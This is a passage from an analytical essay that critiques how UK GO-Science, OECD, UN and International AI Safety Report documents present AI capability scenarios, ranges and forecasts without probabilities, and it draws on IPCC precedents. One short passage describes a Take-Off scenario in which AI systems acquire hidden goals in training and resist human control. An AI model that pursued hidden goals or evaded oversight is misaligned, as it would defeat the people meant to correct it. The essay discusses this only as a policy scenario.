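| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five stories share three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, adoption is cautious and few jobs are lost outside junior and routine roles. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly catch up with proprietary ones, which spreads the economic gains but also gives criminals and hostile states powerful tools.

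In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, progress continues and AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and employment holds up. In Transformation Economy, firms automate as much as they can, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes to two American companies. GO-Science gives both scenarios the same capability score, so the difference between a boom and a slump comes entirely from how people use the technology.

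Take-Off is the only scenario for the third trajectory. In it, AI automates its own research, and from 2029 leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These systems have also picked up hidden goals during training, which lead them to resist human control. Governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings.

### The reasons for giving no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues say that the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to assign accurate likelihoods, and that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. This is a weaker reason for giving no probabilities at all than it sounds, because probabilities exist to express uncertainty. Even someone who knew nothing about AI could consider the four scenarios equally likely. Low confidence does justify a warning that the numbers are rough and may change quickly.

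GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report, and its explanation for using scenarios in effect gives a reason for leaving them out. It distinguishes risk, where the odds can be known or calculated, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities will not resolve deep uncertainty. This argument fits some of the report's subject matter, such as how voters will react to mass unemployment, but it fits AI capability less well. More data on compute, research productivity and test results would narrow the range of sensible expectations for 2030, even if it did not settle the question.

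A better argument for leaving out probabilities comes from how the scenarios work. Probabilities are easiest to assign to outcomes that do not overlap and that together cover every case. But GO-Science writes that the real future will include elements of each of its scenarios and could pass from one into another. Each scenario also combines outcomes on six uncertainties with dozens of details, such as a market correction in 2028. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable, so the chance of any one coming true as written is close to zero. A figure like 0.1% would be accurate but useless to an official.

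This argument does not apply to the three trajectories on which the stories are built. GO-Science could have defined slow, continuing and accelerating progress by a measurable threshold and given a rough probability for each. The OECD could have done the same for its scenarios, which already lie along a single scale. Hobbs and colleagues point out that their four scenarios do not cover every possibility, since progress might be rapid until 2027 and then stop. But every path reaches some point on the scale in 2030, and one could estimate how likely each point is.

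GO-Science wrote the British scenarios on the assumption that the UK government would do nothing new about AI, so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. In the 2023 set, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Any probability given to these scenarios would therefore be conditional on inaction. Forecasters can estimate conditional probabilities, but a hurried reader could easily mistake one for a prediction about the actual world.

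### Judgements in the choice of scenarios

A team that gives no probabilities still has to choose which scenarios to include, and leaving one out affects readers much as giving it a probability of zero would.

The OECD's first scenario is a plateau, in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. The British set has no such scenario. GO-Science explains that even its lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today" (2026). In its Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answers, and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. This is close to the OECD's second scenario, so an official who read only the British set could mistake an outcome near the middle of the OECD's range for the slowest progress AI might make.

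GO-Science had later evidence, and the decision was probably right for the plateau that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Their stalled systems manage four-hour software tasks in 2030, whereas GO-Science puts the figure at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. GO-Science could still have included a scenario in which progress stalls at the 2026 level, but it did not. The exclusion also predates this evidence. In 2023 GO-Science sorted the influences on AI into uncertain ones, which it varied between scenarios, and "more certain" ones, which it kept in the background of all five. The second group included the continued improvement of frontier models over the next few years.

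The first key finding of the 2026 report is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. GO-Science lists this among themes that recur across most or all of its futures. But it wrote no future in which capabilities stop increasing, so the recurrence adds no evidence beyond what went into the scenarios. The finding is a confident forecast, even though likelihoods are outside the report's scope.

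In GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, only Take-Off has a capability score above 3, and it has the lowest possible security score. The 2023 set had two scenarios with the highest capability score, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a 4. GO-Science merged them in 2026 because they overlapped, and kept the lower score. As a result, no scenario combines rapid progress with good security, and officials cannot use the set to separate the effects of speed from the effects of losing control. GO-Science may well be right to link rapid progress with poor security, since researchers would have less time to find and fix faults.

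The number of scenarios matters because readers who aren't given probabilities may well treat them all as equally likely. Read that way, the OECD's set implies a 25% chance of a stall and a 25% chance of acceleration, while GO-Science's British set implies no chance of a stall and a 20% chance of acceleration. The difference comes from the choice of scenarios, not from evidence about AI. GO-Science wrote two scenarios for each of its slower trajectories and one for the fastest.

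The choice of experts also involves judgement. Seven of the OECD's nine interviewees worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the employer of an eighth, Sandbrink, provides part of the report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has no evident connection to it. Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD to integrate the four scenarios into that edition, and they describe the collaboration openly. But a minister who read the same four scenarios in an OECD paper and in the safety report might think that two groups of experts had arrived at them separately.

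Bengio and colleagues also shortened the scenarios. They kept the descriptions, pathways and analogues, but left out the variants, the arguments for and against each scenario, and the OECD's account of the performance the interviewees expected. The omitted parts were the ones that gave readers some basis for ranking the four scenarios.

The British scenarios are not fully independent of the OECD's either. GO-Science thanks a Hamish Hobbs, presumably the OECD paper's lead author, among its outside experts, and the two accounts of accelerating progress describe what robots can do in almost identical words.

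### The OECD's acceleration rule

The task lengths in the OECD's scenarios come from simple rules applied to METR's time horizon. For software tasks at 50% success, Hobbs and colleagues start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Elsewhere they give the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 217 minutes, which is probably a slip, since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops. If progress continues, the doubling time stays at seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.

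If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 7 months, the second 6.3, the third 5.67, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)² + … + 7(0.9)ⁿ⁻¹ = 70(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Ten doublings take about 46 months and twenty take about 61. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than six years. The horizon grows without limit as the 70th month approaches, and the formula has no finite value after that.

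Hobbs and colleagues give no start date. In the steady scenario, the horizon grows from 137 minutes to 24 days by mid-2030, which takes eight doublings, or 56 months. Counting back gives a start around the end of October 2025. This matches the paper's information cut-off, although results for some other kinds of task imply earlier dates. If the accelerating curve starts then, it becomes vertical in August 2031, about 14 months after the scenario ends.

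Readers of the scenario see none of this, because Hobbs and colleagues cap the horizon at 43,830 minutes, the length of a calendar month, and label everything above that "more than 1 month". The accelerating horizon passes this mark in spring 2029. Without the cap, it would reach about 5.4 million minutes by mid-2030, or some 45 years of full-time work. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 instead would give about 190 years. The curve is nearly vertical by then, so moving the start date by less than three months changes the result fourfold.

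Hobbs and colleagues have a good reason for the cap. They assume that the time horizon stops being a reliable measure beyond a month, and a figure of 45 or 190 years would have looked far more meaningful than it is. But the cap also makes the two faster scenarios look similar. An official comparing "24 days" with "more than 1 month" might guess that they differ by a factor of two, when under the OECD's own rules they differ by a factor of more than 150.

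The unit is also confusing. METR measures how long people spend working on a task, but the OECD's days and months count all 24 hours of each day. Its 24 days are therefore 576 hours of work, or more than 14 forty-hour weeks, and its month is about 18 such weeks. Most readers will picture a much shorter project.

Hobbs and colleagues call the figure of 10% "relatively arbitrary" and say when the scenario would come about under other assumptions.

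| Time saved on each doubling | All doublings fit within | OECD's date for the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 months | 2027 |
| 10% | 70 months | 2030 |
| 3% | 233 months | 2034 |
| None | No limit | 2037 |

The scenario has no stated threshold for how long a task AI must complete before it counts as having arrived. The threshold must be much longer than a month, because if task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2030 and with 80% success in about 2032. Whatever the threshold, the date AI reaches it moves by seven years when the assumed saving changes from 3% to 30%, and nobody has measured the saving.

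No real quantity can grow without limit in a finite time. Shortages of chips or electricity, or the time experiments take, would slow the process at some point. The formula therefore does not show that acceleration will happen.

A 2030 end date also hides any acceleration that comes later. If AI improves slowly until 2029 and then takes off in 2031, the scenario that fits best is "Progress Slows". This hardly matters for a spending plan that runs to 2029, but it matters a great deal for a power station or a school curriculum, which will be in use for longer. GO-Science partly deals with the problem by adding an outlook to 2040 to each of its scenarios. In the Slow Burn outlook, it warns that a lull could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later.

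### The climate dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists have also argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It declined to call any of them more likely than the others. Its next assessment combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by the end of the century.

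Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to scenarios without probabilities. Warming of 1.4°C and warming of 5.8°C call for very different policies, he argued, and officials cannot judge how serious the danger is unless they know roughly how likely each is. If the experts who built the scenarios would not estimate the odds, users would have to supply their own, usually with less knowledge. Some would treat every scenario as equally likely, and others would choose whichever suited them. Schneider accepted that the experts' estimates would be subjective, but he wanted them to make the estimates and explain their reasoning.

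Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that year. They argued that scientists estimate probabilities from repeated observations, and the twenty-first century cannot be repeated. Each scenario also depends on a long series of social choices that must be consistent with one another, so one cannot draw population, income and technology from separate distributions and combine them freely. They feared that asking experts for odds would produce spurious precision and lead people to dismiss the uncertainty.

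Both sides had a point, but Schneider's concern about users proved justified. A later generation of climate scenarios included RCP8.5, a very high-emissions scenario that leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers, policymakers and journalists had come to treat it as "business as usual", the future to expect without further climate policy. Its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it required a roughly fivefold increase in coal use. Hausfather and Peters thought that current policies pointed to about 3°C. They wanted scientists to distinguish worst cases from likely outcomes, partly because exaggerating the baseline makes the problem look harder to solve than it is.

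Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is weaker for AI capabilities in 2030 than it was for emissions in 2100. The period is about four years instead of a hundred, so fewer social choices can affect the outcome, and forecasters will soon learn how well they did. The objection still applies to the wider British scenarios, which include elections, wars and trade controls. This is another reason to give probabilities for the capability trajectories but not for the wider scenarios built on them.

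Misreading AI scenarios in the way Hausfather and Peters described could either overstate or understate expected progress. "Progress Continues" sounds the most like business as usual, and officials may adopt it as their central expectation because of its name. Campaigners who want strict regulation could present "Take-Off" as the official British view of where AI is heading, and companies that oppose regulation could do the same with "Slow Burn". GO-Science states plainly that none of its scenarios is a prediction, and the IPCC had given similar warnings about its own.

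### Stress-testing policies

Officials can still learn a lot from scenarios without probabilities. In the stress test GO-Science describes, a policy team examines a proposal under all five scenarios. For each one, the team asks what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or change now. Actions that recur in several scenarios become priorities.

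A hypothetical scheme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI would probably do well in Augmented Growth, where many new roles appear in AI integration and oversight. In Slow Burn it would have fewer people to help, but also few new roles to prepare them for. In Transformation Economy the new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so a course in managing AI systems would prepare people for the wrong work. Tax revenue would also fall and welfare costs would rise. A team that worked through these scenarios might add courses for care work, or make the curriculum easy to change each year. Both changes are cheap, so the team wouldn't need to know how likely Transformation Economy is.

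Probabilities become necessary when protection is expensive. Suppose that a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. On a simple comparison of average costs, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 10%. The stress test shows that the safeguard would work in that scenario, but the official has to find out elsewhere, or guess, whether the chance is nearer 2% or 20%. A rough estimate would be enough, such as whether most informed people would put the chance above or below 10%.

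In a GO-Science case study, the Department of Health and Social Care made its own judgement of this sort by treating high AI capability as a baseline assumption. It tested its strategy against only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Its officials reasoned that the question for the health service was how to deploy and govern advanced AI and capture its value, not whether such AI would exist. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the adapted scenarios were credible.

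In effect, the department gave no weight to a slowdown. That is a defensible reading of the evidence, and three scenarios are easier to examine closely than five. But in both of the scenarios it dropped, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, public attitudes also deter some uses of AI in healthcare, which could disrupt the department's plans however capable the technology became.

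## Ranges without a most likely value

An official who wants to know how much weight to give a slowdown or an acceleration can turn from the scenarios to the numbers, many of which are ranges. For example, algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year, and AI systems have doubled the length of the tasks they can do every four to seven months. The writers often give no central estimate, meaning the single value (a median, a mean or a best guess) that they think best represents what they expect.

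### Three meanings of a range

Suppose an engineer tells a town council that the river will crest at between two and six metres. She may mean that her best estimate is three metres but her gauge is poor. She may mean that she asked five hydrologists, whose answers ranged from two to six. Or she may mean only that she can't rule out any level in between.

If the range expresses measurement error, it has a centre, and the evidence supports values near the centre better than values at the ends. More data will usually narrow the range. If the range expresses the spread among experts, it also has a centre, provided somebody counts the answers. But its width shows how much the experts disagree, which may be different from how wrong they are. For example, five hydrologists who use the same faulty model could agree to within half a metre and all be wrong by more than that.

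A range of outcomes that nobody can rule out has no central estimate until someone judges how likely each outcome is. The range also tends to widen as the engineer consults more people, because one person with a plausible reason to expect seven metres is enough to extend it. Before paying for a six-metre wall, the council needs to know whether six metres is nearly as likely as three, or a one-in-a-thousand event that the engineer was too careful to dismiss.

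### Algorithmic efficiency

Bengio and colleagues write twice in their 2026 chapter on capabilities that algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold per year. The range comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used results from about 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. The results show how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Ho and Besiroglu's team fitted a formula for the prediction error *L*:

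L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The researchers represented better algorithms by letting the effective values of *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the actual values stayed the same. They took the growth rate that best fit the data as the rate of algorithmic progress. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted results they had held back.

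In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to about 14 months. The central estimate means that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.7 per year (2^(12/8.4)), with an interval from about 1.8 to 6.3.

The range "two to six" thus reflects measurement error around a known central estimate, which is much closer to two than to six. An official who takes the midpoint will assume fourfold annual progress, which compounds to a factor of 256 over four years, compared with 53 under the central estimate.

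Bengio and colleagues do give a central figure, threefold per year, but only near the end of the chapter, in a passage on challenges for policymakers. They write that studies suggest this rate but are "unable to rule out" rates from two to six. That wording makes a statistical interval sound like a set of outcomes nobody can exclude. Earlier in the chapter, they follow the range with a sentence about experts disagreeing over whether the growth can last, so a reader could also take two and six as the positions of two opposing groups of experts. The team had easy access to the central estimate, since Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 study, belonged to the writing group.

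The passage for policymakers also contains what looks like an arithmetic error. According to Bengio and colleagues, if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But at the upper bound of sixfold progress a year, four years would give a factor of 6⁴ = 1,296. Annual gains of two- and threefold give factors of 16 and 81, so the published figure fits the lower part of the range. It is probably close to the expected case, but officials may read it as the extreme one.

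Hobbs and colleagues cite the same 2024 study in their OECD paper but do the reverse, giving the halving time of roughly eight months without the interval. An official would need both documents to get the whole result.

The safety reports have presented the rate of algorithmic progress differently in each edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives a range of 1.5 to 3 times per year, with no central value. Bengio's 2025 edition gives threefold and notes that this figure is more uncertain than the other inputs. The 2026 edition gives a range of two to six. Both ends of the range are higher than in the first edition, but this doesn't show that algorithmic progress sped up between the two. The study behind the 2026 range came out in March 2024, two months before the interim report.

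Newer work points to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and estimates efficiency gains that are higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on progress beyond human-level AI, cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold per year. The top of the range in the 2026 safety report is therefore a central estimate elsewhere. A sixfold rate looks like an outlier to a reader who has seen only "two to six", but a reader who had also seen a central value could have noticed that the evidence was moving upwards.

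An interval around a smooth trend can also hide unevenness in the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single design change, the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. At very small scales, ten years of algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of only 20, compared with 22,000 on an earlier estimate. A factor of 20 in ten years is about 1.35 per year, below the bottom of the published range. If progress depends on rare changes like this, the important question for 2030 is whether another will arrive, which readers can't tell from a confidence interval for the average rate since 2012.

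### From stagnation to beyond human level

Bengio and colleagues conclude from the OECD scenarios that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly range from stagnation to levels that exceed human cognitive performance. Hobbs and colleagues write that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of their scenarios.

The ends of the range come from different people. Some of the experts the OECD consulted thought a halt in progress was plausible. Some thought superintelligence was plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades. A range that includes everything any of them considered possible has to be very wide. It would be just as wide if every expert had put a 90% chance on steady growth and 5% on each extreme.

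Governments can still take such a range as a reason not to plan for only one outcome, but they can't tell from it how surprising either end would be. It is also almost impossible to prove wrong, because nearly any state of AI in 2030 would fall inside it.

### Doubling every four to seven months

The range in the executive summary of the United Nations report looks far more precise. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that the best AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It adds that if "this rate of improvement" continues, agents will soon do work that takes a human programmer days or weeks.

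Doubling times of four and seven months, however, lead to very different task lengths. After *t* months, a doubling time of *d* months multiplies the length of tasks by 2^(t/d).

| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |
| 36 | 35 times | 512 times | 14 |
| 48 | 116 times | 4,096 times | 35 |

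If GO-Science's figure of 12 hours for February 2026 grows for 48 months, it reaches about 1,400 hours at the slow end of the range, or 35 forty-hour weeks. At the fast end it reaches about 49,000 hours, or some 25 years of full-time work. These projections are conditional, and nobody knows how to test an AI system on a 25-year task. But they show that a range good enough for a decision about next year is nearly useless for one about 2030, because the ratio between its two ends doubles about every nine months.

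Readers can't find a most likely value by taking the middle of the range, because the middle can be calculated in several ways. A doubling time of 5.5 months, halfway between four and seven, multiplies task length by 424 over 48 months. Averaging the number of doublings (6.9 and 12) gives a factor of 689, and averaging the two final growth factors gives 2,106. Only the panel could have told readers which of these, if any, was closest to what it expected.

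The two ends of the range probably describe different periods. METR's original seven-month doubling time, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), covers the years since 2019, though METR noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The faster doubling after October 2024 appears in a chart later in the United Nations report. The panel adapted the chart from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which links the change to the rise of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

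If this is where the range comes from, it describes a shift to a faster rate, and the current doubling time should be near its lower end. The panel also made the range wider than its chart supports. Over 48 months, the chart's doubling times of 6.6 and 4.6 months multiply task length by about 155 and 1,380, a ninefold difference, while the panel's range gives a 35-fold difference.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from changes to the test. In January 2026, METR released a new version with more long tasks. A forum summary, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, reports that this shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. Both estimates cover growth since 2023, but projecting them over 48 months gives time horizons that differ by a factor of about five.

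METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

The measurements also contain ordinary error. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper limit of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would move a projection by only five to eight months. But an error in the doubling time compounds for as long as the projection runs.

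### The single path in the UN report

In section 3.1, on the science of AI and its trajectories, the United Nations panel reports no split among experts over the future pace of progress. It writes that capability improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating. Although a heading refers to possible "trajectories", in the plural, the panel describes only one sequence of developments.

In the short term, the panel expects larger models, mainstream use of reasoning models and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects AI that can reason about causes, networks of agents, and closer integration with robots. In the long term, it expects "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration of the technology. The panel gives no dates for these stages. It says that shortages of energy and high-quality data hamper steady progress, but does not mention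 that progress might stop.

The sequence therefore ends with the outcome that one side of the dispute over pace predicts and the other doubts. Elsewhere in the report, the panel writes that "some forecasters expect" the use of AI in coding to accelerate capability advances, but mentions no forecasters who expect otherwise. Its list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions includes productivity, jobs, biological misuse and the environment, but not the pace of AI progress. An official who read only this report could easily think experts had settled the question.

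The omission is surprising, since the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. It could be reasonable because the report is short and preliminary, 40 members had to agree on it in broad terms, and by mid-2026 a plateau at the 2025 level was no longer credible. But a slowdown from a higher level was still possible, and if the members had come to think it unlikely, that would have been an important finding to include.

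The same panel presented the economic effects of AI much better, because it gave the middle of the forecasts and the source of the disagreement as well as the range. It reports that macroeconomic forecasts span an order of magnitude and describes a low, a middle and an extreme estimate. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast for growth in American total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, is roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. It adds in a footnote that most of the disagreement is within scenarios, meaning that experts who assume the same AI progress still disagree about its economic effects.

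### What the OECD's interviewees expected

For an OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues asked nine experts what peak performance they expected AI systems to achieve reliably by 2030, and how capable they expected the most general system to be. They report in section 4 that the experts described levels matching "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", the middle two of the four scenarios. They add that all the experts considered a wide range of scenarios plausible.

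This expectation disappears from the parts of the paper that busy people read, and from the 2026 safety report.

| Text | What readers learn about expectations for 2030 |
|---|---|
| OECD paper, section 4 | Experts expected levels matching the middle two scenarios but found a wide range plausible |
| OECD paper, executive summary | All four scenarios are plausible, the experts' views "aligned with this assessment", and they had low confidence in their predictions |
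| OECD paper, abstract and conclusions | The plausible range runs from a plateau to AI that surpasses human abilities |
| 2026 safety report, chapter on capabilities | All four scenarios are plausible, and progress could range from stagnation to beyond human level |
| 2026 safety report, executive summary | Progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically |

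Nothing in the later rows is false, because the experts did consider the extremes possible. But the rows leave out a separate finding, which is what the experts expected. The change begins at the end of section 4 itself, where Hobbs and colleagues say that the experts' assessments align with evidence that all the scenarios and variants are plausible.

There is a good case for leaving the expectation out of a summary. Nine people are too few to represent the field, and the OECD did not choose them for forecasting skill. They disagreed considerably and had little confidence in their answers. If a summary had included the expectation, journalists might have reported a few interviews as an OECD forecast of slow or steady progress.

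The interviewees' expectation may well also have been too low. The slow scenario's two-day software tasks are only two doublings above GO-Science's figure for February 2026, counting a day as 24 hours.

The case against leaving out what the experts expected is stronger, at least for the OECD's own summary, where Hobbs and colleagues use the same nine people as evidence of uncertainty. If nine interviews are enough to show that experts lack confidence, they are also enough to show what those experts expected. The summary could have reported both in one sentence: "The nine experts we interviewed expected slowing or steady progress, but with low confidence, and some thought that a stall or superintelligence was possible."

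Leaving out the experts' expectation also makes the extremes look more likely. Section 4 places a stall and an acceleration at the edges of what the experts expected, but the summaries give them the same standing as the two middle scenarios. Many of the interviewees worked on the safety report, so it was almost certainly written with knowledge of the interviews.

With the missing sentence, a finance ministry that needs a baseline for employment and tax revenue could have started from the middle scenarios, though even these are far apart. The sentence would have been less useful to a security agency preparing for AI that escapes human control. The agency needs to know how likely the extreme case is, which is hard to infer from the interviewees' expectations because they were not asked for probabilities.

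### How the IPCC lost and regained a best estimate

Climate scientists have faced a similar choice over climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and withdrew the best estimate, explaining in a footnote that the lines of evidence did not agree on a value.

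The conflict was mainly between observations and models. Several studies of the warming since the nineteenth century estimated about 2°C or a little less, while the climate models averaged slightly more than 3°C. The IPCC did not average the two results, which might have produced a value that neither line of evidence supports.

In 2021 the IPCC restored the best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. By then, researchers had a good explanation for the low values. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed slowly, which helped preserve low clouds that reflect sunlight. Because these regions should eventually catch up, the historical record probably understates long-term warming. Scientists had also learned more about how clouds respond to heat. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined this knowledge with the historical record and evidence from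 ancient climates, and found that all three were compatible with a value near 3°C.

The IPCC's 2013 assessment is a precedent for giving no central estimate when the evidence conflicts. But the IPCC told readers that it had left the estimate out and explained why. It also attached probabilities to the range, and judged a climate sensitivity above 6°C very unlikely. Bengio and colleagues attach no probability to their range, which runs from stagnation to beyond human level, and do not mention that the OECD's experts had an expectation.

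Tests of software tasks show very rapid progress, while evidence from workplaces often looks less impressive. The 2021 estimate also suggests that researchers might help resolve this dispute over pace by showing how much of the gap arises because test tasks are tidier than real work. The two kinds of evidence might then point to a similar rate.

The comparison with climate sensitivity is limited because the pace of AI progress depends on investment and new methods, and may have changed by the time anyone has measured it. Climate sensitivity hardly changes while scientists study it, so they can keep refining the same estimate.

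### The ice missing from the sea-level range

A range can also leave out the process that worries many scientists most, as the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise did. Across its emissions scenarios, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the available models could not represent them. Glaciers there had recently sped up, and scientists disagreed about how much ice they might shed into the sea.

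The IPCC disclosed the exclusion and declined to give a best estimate or an upper bound. But 59 centimetres was the largest number in the range, so it was easy to read as a maximum. The top of the range had been 88 centimetres in 2001, so a casual reader could have concluded that the danger had shrunk. In 2013, when the IPCC felt able to include an estimate for rapid ice flow, its likely range for the end of the century was 26 to 82 centimetres.

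Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors and studied the organisation's documents to find out why its 2007 report had no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. In a 2012 article in *Social Studies of Science*, they concluded that new observations had undermined the earlier consensus, and that the way the IPCC selected authors and organised them into writing groups also made it harder for them to agree on a range of possible futures.

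Two of the AI ranges have similar gaps. Ho and colleagues measured improvements only in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and excluded later enhancements such as fine-tuning and methods that let a model reason step by step. Bengio and colleagues write that recent gains come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training, yet they present "two to six" as the rate for algorithmic efficiency in general. The excluded gains are hard to express as a saving in training compute, much as the ice was hard to model.

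The United Nations range of four to seven months describes past growth, so extending it to 2030 assumes that the doubling time will stay within that range. The two sides in the dispute over pace expect it to move outside the range, in opposite directions. It could fall well below four months if AI takes over much of AI research, or rise far above seven if money or chips run short. The 35-fold spread after 48 months covers neither case.

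## Probabilities collected from forecasters

A few statements about pace in the 2026 safety report include probabilities. Bengio writes in the foreword that his team drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved". The OECD supplied scenarios and the institute supplied forecasts. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying who predicts well.

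Bengio and colleagues take forecasts from the institute's work about electricity, driverless cars, mathematics and the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress. The last two are the most relevant to the dispute over the pace of AI capability growth.

### How the institute gets its numbers

The institute usually questions specialists and superforecasters separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site were both mainly about geopolitics.

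The organisers then write questions whose answers can be checked later. For an event, each respondent gives a probability. For a quantity, such as the best AI score on a test by the end of 2030, each respondent gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. A respondent whose 25th percentile is 40 thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the score will be 40 or lower.

To encourage honest answers, Murphy's team adds accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by stating what she really believes. The Brier score, a standard rule for yes-or-no questions, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is her stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she really thinks the chance is *q*, she expects a score of

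*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The incentive is probably weaker for distant events, since nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030.

The institute usually reports each group's median, which a single extreme answer barely changes. It also asks conditional questions, in which respondents estimate how likely an event is if something else happens first. If two groups disagree about the event but agree once they assume the condition, they probably disagree mainly about whether the condition will be met.

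Other methods are designed to produce agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, receive feedback and answer again until they approach a consensus. This is less useful to an official who wants to know how much the experts disagreed at first.

### Six years of progress in two

METR (2025) ran the pilot study on acceleration with the institute and published the results in August 2025. Only 18 people took part: ten superforecasters and eight experts invited for their technical AI research or their experience of forecasting AI progress. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done machine learning research. METR warns that the eight do not represent AI experts generally. Bengio and colleagues call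 the study a pilot but do not give the number of respondents.

The 18 forecasters estimated the probability that "before 2029, there is a two-year period" in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years to the start of 2024. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. Bengio and colleagues omit the important 2029 deadline and say only "the next few years".

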